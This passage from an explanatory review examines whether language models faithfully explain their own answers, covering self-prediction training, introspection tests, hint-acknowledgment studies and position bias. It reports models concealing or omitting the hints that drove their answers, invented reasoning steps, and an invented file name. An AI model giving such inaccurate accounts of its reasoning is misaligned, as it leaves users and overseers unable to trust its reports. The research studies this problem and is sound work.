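In one of their examples, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. The function actually returns values from 2 to 11, because it adds "min" to a random number below "max".

The researchers' system, CHIVE, investigates such cases in four steps:

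1. The model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behavior.
3. An Opus agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior occurs after each edit.
4. A model acting as judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In the example, Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. When the agent deleted the rest of the program and kept only the function, Gemma was still wrong about 93% of the time. The mistake therefore came from the input names, not the surrounding code.

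Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out cases in between. They don't treat the agent's written explanations as correct, since these may miss important causes. All the labels come from measured changes, so a weak investigator can overlook interesting edits but can't produce a wrong label by misjudging a cause.

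The false claims are hard to dismiss, because each is a cause that the agent thought worth testing.

#### Looking inside the model

Karvonen and colleagues first asked whether tools for reading a model's internal state help predict these results. Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could use one of three tools. An activation oracle answers questions about the model's internal state, a natural-language autoencoder describes that state in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the concepts active in it.

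The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as alternative predictors. The score is the probability that a random true claim gets a higher estimate than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
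| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same with more tool calls, with a second target model, and without the filters that Karvonen and colleagues used to select clear cases.

The tools' descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behavior, but rarely that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included such a link for only 0.6% of the claims where one existed. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as a default setting for a different tool. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned famous streamers. These descriptions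 led the predictor to misjudge a claim it had judged correctly from the transcript alone.

The predictors were not allowed to edit the prompt or change the model's internal state, because then they could have run the experiment. So these results are not evidence against context attribution, which works by running experiments.

#### What training achieved

Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to answer the same kind of question about themselves. After one of its responses, the model receives a claim about an edit and has to answer yes or no. Qwen3-8B was trained on about 37,000 claims and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Opus had investigated the smaller model, but the larger one investigated itself, so its gains can't have come from copying a stronger model.

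Both models improved substantially on new claims and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's score. They did the same on claims from PETRI, a tool that tests models for harmful behavior in simulated scenarios, although none of the training data came from PETRI.

A harder test of generalization used a kind of question that the models had not trained on. The prompt contained a hint, and the model had to say whether its answer would change without it. In one version, a user asked for a moral judgment and gave their own opinion first. In the other, a multiple-choice question came with a cue, such as a professor's supposed answer. Half the hints had made a difference, so guessing is right 50% of the time. These accuracies follow from the error rates in the paper:

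| | Qwen3-8B: opinion | Qwen3-8B: cue | Qwen3.5-397B: opinion | Qwen3.5-397B: cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 50% | 50% | 59% |
| Trained | 87% | 65% | 56% | 72% |
| Opus 4.8, from the transcript | 78% | 83% | 65% | 80% |

Training helped in all four cases, which is good evidence that the skill carries over to new tasks. Before training, Qwen3-8B said that nearly every hint had mattered, and Qwen3.5-397B said that none of the opinions had. But the gains were uneven, and even after training, Qwen3.5-397B recognized only 11% of the opinions that had changed its answer.

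Earlier methods seem to have generalized less. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hase and Potts, who trained models to reason in a way that reveals what affects their answers. Their method gained 35 points on questions with hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

#### Self-knowledge or a good theory

A model could pass these tests by observing something about its own processing, or by learning general facts about how it behaves. To separate the two, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. The training therefore seems to have taught the models general facts about how a particular model behaves, which any similar model could learn.

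Other evidence on this question is mixed. A 2026 study by Li, Guo and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction in the same two models on the narrower task with hints. Models' own explanations also helped readers more than other models' explanations did, as the sixth section describes.

The source of the knowledge may not matter much to an applicant or an auditor as long as the predictions are right. But it affects how far to trust the predictions in a new situation, because a learned theory may fail on behavior unlike anything in the training data.

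A model has little opportunity to game this kind of training, because each answer is compared with a measured result instead of a grader's opinion. The labels also describe the model as it was before training, so it can't improve its score by changing its behavior. If training changes its behavior anyway, the model ends up describing how it used to behave. Karvonen and colleagues nearly eliminated such changes in one version of Qwen3-8B by penalizing them during training, but this didn't improve its predictions.

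#### Explanations in the model's own words

Yes-or-no predictions help only a user who already suspects the cause. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to write full explanations by imitating the investigation reports, but the results were much weaker.

The larger model's accuracy at saying whether a hint had determined its answer rose from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus. The smaller model learned to cite the hint but not to distinguish when it had mattered. It cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82% of those where it had not.

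The trained models' explanations of other behavior helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong models, which predicted better from the transcript alone. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. Training had made them more plausible to readers but not reliably more faithful.

Imitation may be the problem, as it was for the Gemma models in *EvidenceRL*. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) also train on which explanations pass a test. They explain reward models, which are programs that score responses during chatbot training. Their explainer compares two responses and names features that might account for the difference in score, such as a clearer structure. Another program adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing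 it lowers the score.

The explainer first learned to imitate explanations from GPT-4o. At that stage, 25% to 40% of its explanations passed, depending on the models involved. It then learned to prefer passing explanations to failing ones. After this second stage, 38% to 48% of its explanations passed, and it beat GPT-4o on all three reward models.

So more than half of the explanations still failed. The test also has a loophole, because a vague feature such as "more helpful" lets the rewriting program improve the response in several ways at once. He and colleagues ask for narrow features and minimal edits to limit this. Their test only passes or fails each feature, so the explainer learns which features affect the score but not which affects it most.

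## Why explanations lag behind answers

Models got better at predicting their own behavior when researchers trained them on measured effects. Ordinary training includes few such measurements, which may be one reason explanations are weak. Models may also have little access to their own computation, default to conventional reasons, or overlook evidence in parts of a long input. Another possible reason is that some outcomes fit several explanations equally well.

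### What training rewards

Developers usually train a model by rewarding answers that match a reference or responses that people prefer. Both are easy to check, but testing whether an explanation is faithful takes an experiment, such as rerunning the model with altered evidence. People who compare two responses can't see what either one depended on, so they may prefer the more convincing explanation. This training should make answers more accurate and explanations more plausible, but improve faithfulness only incidentally.

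If that is right, a model that learns to exploit a shortcut shouldn't become more likely to mention it. Researchers test this by planting hints and checking whether a model mentions a hint when its answer switches to the hinted option. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The most direct evidence for the training account is the finding that a model still acknowledged hints less than 2% of the time after reinforcement learning led it to use them more because they earned reward.

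Young's experiment tested 12 open reasoning models from nine developers on 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong option. In the 10,276 cases where the model switched its answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
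| Tags in the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The models disclosed hints involving cheating more often than those involving social pressure, possibly because safety training rewards models for flagging misconduct. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

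The share of hints that models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but QwQ acknowledged 56.3% of hints and OLMo 81.0%, which suggests that training matters more than size.

The absolute rates are much less certain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the 2025 study, possibly because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge was more lenient. For the professor's hint, another grading method gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Young also ran each question only once with the hint and once without it, so some of the switches may have happened by chance.

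The models also mentioned the hint more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, about 87.5% of the time versus about 28.6% in a rough keyword count. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment in what the user sees. But the prompt told them to select an answer and didn't ask for reasons, so they may have just replied briefly without hiding anything. Zhou and colleagues' results in the fifth section are better evidence of omission, because their prompt asked what the answer depended on.

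The main evidence against the training account comes from Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. Mayne and colleagues found signs that its explanations became more informative during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. So training that rewards good answers and pleasing responses doesn't seem to damage faithfulness, though it may still give faithfulness too little weight. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned a new behavior long before it could describe that behavior faithfully. If this holds more generally, explanations could improve with each generation of models and still lag behind answers.

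### Limited access to the model's own computation

A model performs billions of computations for every word it writes, and almost none of them appear in the text. When a user asks why it gave an answer, the model may have to reconstruct its reasons from the conversation, as someone else reading it would.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a well-known example of a model misdescribing how it reached an answer. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. Combining the two gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its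 own way of doing it.

The example shows that a model can describe its method wrongly, but it shows less about whether a model can identify the evidence behind its answer. The model correctly named both numbers that determined the answer. Similarly, a loan model could be wrong about *how* it combined card balances with income and still be right that these were the two fields that mattered.

Written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer either. Claude's steps for the square root of 0.64 matched what researchers saw inside the model. For the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation that researchers found no trace of inside the model. When the user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it.

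#### Tests of introspection

If models had no special access to their own processing, their reports about it should be no better than an outsider's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this by planting concepts inside Claude models. The experimenter first records the internal activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in the model. The experimenter then adds that activity to the model's processing during an unrelated conversation and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought.

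Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. They did so before the concept had affected any text they could have read, so they can't have inferred it from their own words. Other models did this less often. Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail, and that the rest of a model's description may be made up.

Another of Lindsey's tests is closer to the task of explaining an answer. The experimenter inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if the experimenter had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier processing, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model's account of its output therefore depended partly on its internal state, but the experiment also shows that an injected concept can make that account false.

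Later studies support the view that models have some introspective access. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept during one turn of a conversation and removed it before asking the model about it, so the transcript was the same with or without the injection. Under some prompts, the model's responses still contained information about which concept had been injected. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found that reports varied with hidden changes when the visible text stayed the same. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models can access information about their own behavior that an outside observer lacks, but that this ability transfers poorly between tasks and models.

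The advantage is small for ordinary explanations. The table shows the results by family from Mayne and colleagues' comparison of models' own explanations with those of other models. The scores are normalized gains, the measure from the sixth section.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
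| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Every model family did better with its own explanations. The Gemma models don't write hidden reasoning before they answer, so their advantage can't come from rereading it. By contrast, Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction in two 8-billion-parameter models.

Some of the apparent lack of access may be a reporting problem. Nguyen and colleagues could predict from a model's internal state which of its explanations would score highest and lowest on sufficiency, so the state contained information about explanation quality that the model hadn't used to improve its explanations. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspection tests, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better.

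Better introspection may also not let a model directly observe which evidence its decision depended on. To know that, the model has to know what it would have decided if the application had been different, but it processed only the application it received. Even a complete record of that run wouldn't directly show what the model would have done if the card balances had been lower. It might have to work through the altered application to find out, as an experimenter does.

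### Conventional and conspicuous reasons

A model's training data contains many explanations of why lenders reject people, and most of them mention debt. When the model explains a rejection, it is most likely to give the usual reasons, whether or not this rejection depended on them. Words that stand out in the application may also be more likely to appear in the explanation, even if they didn't affect the decision.

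If this account is right, models will do worst when the real cause is something people wouldn't normally mention. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a model invented a file name while calling a tool because of a rule in its instructions to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. A conventional explanation of an invented file name would be unlikely to include a formatting rule.

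#### Supporting and contradicting cues

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, studied which words from a text appear in a model's explanation of its label. DeepSeek-R1 labeled about 102,000 news stories, film reviews and short descriptions of things such as companies and albums, and explained each label. Patil also trained simple classifiers that add up a weight for each word, and used the weights to identify which words in a text supported a label and which contradicted it.

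For news stories, explanations of correct labels mentioned on average 53% of the top supporting words and 15% of the top contradicting words. For wrong labels, the figures were 47% and 25%. The differences went in the same direction for the other two kinds of text. Patil concludes that explanations follow predictive words in the input and aren't freely invented.

The rise in "contradicting" words may mean only that DeepSeek-R1 cites evidence for whichever label it chose. Patil defines these words relative to the simple classifier's label, not DeepSeek-R1's. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a story about a football club's profits as business, but DeepSeek-R1 labels it sport and cites the word "league". The study would count "league" as contradicting evidence, although it supports DeepSeek-R1's label.

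Patil also tested whether the labels depended on these words. With the top supporting words removed from the news stories, DeepSeek-R1 labeled 84.8% correctly, compared with 85.4% with random words removed. About 7% of the labels differed between the two conditions. The model's explanations therefore favored words it usually didn't need. The account of conventional reasons predicts this, but the remaining words may also have carried the same information, as in the duplicate case in the fourth section. Removing the contradicting words raised accuracy to 87.7%, so the labels did depend on some words. The study covers only one model, so it can't show whether model families differ.

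#### What any model would have written

Mayne and colleagues' table offers a better test of whether explanations consist mostly of conventional reasons. If they do, another model that gave the same answer should be able to write an explanation that is almost as useful. Across the five families, the other model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what helped the reader was not specific to the model that made the decision.

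But conventional reasons can also be the true ones. Models learned to make decisions and to explain them from much of the same text, so the two often agree. The explanations were most useful for predicting diabetes diagnoses, providing 42.8% of the possible improvement, and least useful for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%. Perhaps the models really relied on textbook risk factors for diabetes, whereas no textbook factor accounts for how they choose between two groups of pedestrians. If so, a conventional explanation is more trustworthy in an ordinary case than in an unusual one.

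### Where the evidence sits

A model may also favor evidence near the beginning or end of a long input. This would distort both its answer and its explanation, because it can't cite a passage it has overlooked. The simplest test is to move a passage to different positions in the input and leave everything else unchanged.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much accuracy depends on where the answer appears among the documents a model is given. Each question came with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and the researchers put that document in five different positions. They measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, using 500 questions in each of four languages.

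| Model, without extended reasoning | Gap in English | Average gap, four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Most models did worst when the document was in the middle, but the effect was small compared with the drop of more than 20 points that earlier research found for GPT-3.5. Part of the remaining gap is probably chance, because the best and worst of five scores almost always differ. Extended reasoning made the two DeepSeek models' scores more even.

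The test scores answers, not citations, but Li and colleagues also looked at why extended reasoning helped, using 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with it. In 27.7% of them, the version without extended reasoning had left out the most relevant document, often while citing others. In another 38.4%, it had failed to reconcile conflicting documents. So choosing the wrong evidence was part of the problem, and extended reasoning reduced it.

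This may be too optimistic about ordinary use, because the other 19 documents were irrelevant ones picked at random, whereas a real search returns passages that resemble the right one. High scores can also hide a bias. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study of four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only on questions of medium difficulty, where accuracy was about 60% to 95%.

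The order of the options still affects strong models when the choice is hard. *Tampered ML* (2026) asks models to compare an original piece of machine-learning research with a version that has a planted flaw. The models often chose the original when it came in one position but not the other. In these cases, Claude Opus 4.6's reasons identified the flaw 92.0% of the time. An explanation can therefore cite good evidence but omit the effect of order on the choice.

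The direction of the bias also varies between models. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that different models favored different positions on a five-point grading scale. Averaging grades over several orderings of the scale brought them closer to human grades only when the model had a strong bias.

The position of evidence in the input is unlikely to be a main cause of the failures in earlier sections. The client profiles in Pawar and colleagues' test had only 18 fields, and models still ranked the fields badly. Position could matter more for an agent that has read 150 web pages, but none of these studies shuffled the evidence and checked whether a ranked explanation changed.

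### Outcomes that fit several explanations

Sometimes a model gives a weak explanation because the outcome alone doesn't show which explanation is right. When one of Karvonen and colleagues' models converted a user's program to MATLAB, it replaced the user's data with a sine wave. Someone who saw only that response might blame the data, the wording of the request or a one-off mistake. Further tests showed that this was a habit tied to MATLAB, since the model also plotted sine waves for other MATLAB requests but never for R or JavaScript.

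If this is a major cause, people should disagree about explanations too, and larger models should have little advantage. Experts who diagnosed failed agent runs often blamed different steps. Nguyen and colleagues found that the sufficiency of an explanation was only weakly related to the model's size or accuracy. Both results fit the predictions, although poor training or limited access could also produce weak explanations in models of every size.

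Part of the lag arises because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues roughly bounded this effect by calculating how well an observer could predict each model if she knew its most likely answer to every question. She would achieve 77.8% of the possible improvement in prediction for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, whereas the models' actual explanations achieved about 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall and a seventh of Gemma's. The rest is due to missing information about the model that a better explanation could, in principle, have provided.

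That limit doesn't cover ambiguity about which factor mattered *most*. In the credit example from the fourth section, the order of the factors depended on the measure even though every effect was known. It also doesn't cover one-off events, such as a jump in a market price, which nobody can rerun.

### Which causes are general and lasting

| Cause | Affects explanations of outside events? | Shared by all families? | Should weaken with better models? |
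|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | Yes | Probably, to different degrees | Only if developers change the rewards |
| Limited self-access | No | Probably | Perhaps |
| Conventional reasons | Yes | Probably | In part |
| Position of evidence | Yes | Yes, but in different directions | Yes, and it already has |
| Several explanations fit | Yes | Yes, and by people | No |

A model's limited access to its own computation can't explain why it misdiagnoses a broken online shop, because the evidence is in the shop's records. If limited access were the main cause of weak explanations, models should explain outside events much better than their own decisions. They diagnose some technical faults well but are poor at identifying the key events behind public outcomes. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but the results suggest that limited access is only part of the problem.

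Models make both kinds of mistake because they favor conventional explanations. One agent blamed the shop's cart service, where the symptoms appeared, and small models attributed students' bad days to stress that the students' phones hadn't measured. More capable models can check the obvious explanation against other evidence, so this tendency should weaken where such evidence exists. The tendency is harder to correct when a model explains its own behavior without an experiment, because nothing in the conversation contradicts the conventional explanation.

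The effect of training is the hardest to predict from model size or general ability. The range in Young's results, from about 40% to 90%, suggests that the problem is widespread but not fixed in size. When a model explains its own decisions or planted faults, developers can measure by experiment which evidence the outcome depended on and reward explanations that match. For a market move or a public event, they would have to base the reward on a reconstruction or a human judgment, and the model could again learn to sound convincing.

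Ambiguity is part of the task, so better models will not remove it. The person asking can reduce it by saying which comparison she wants. For example, "What mattered most?" may have no definite answer, so a rejected loan applicant could instead ask "Which single change would have got me the loan?", which has a definite answer that the lender can test.
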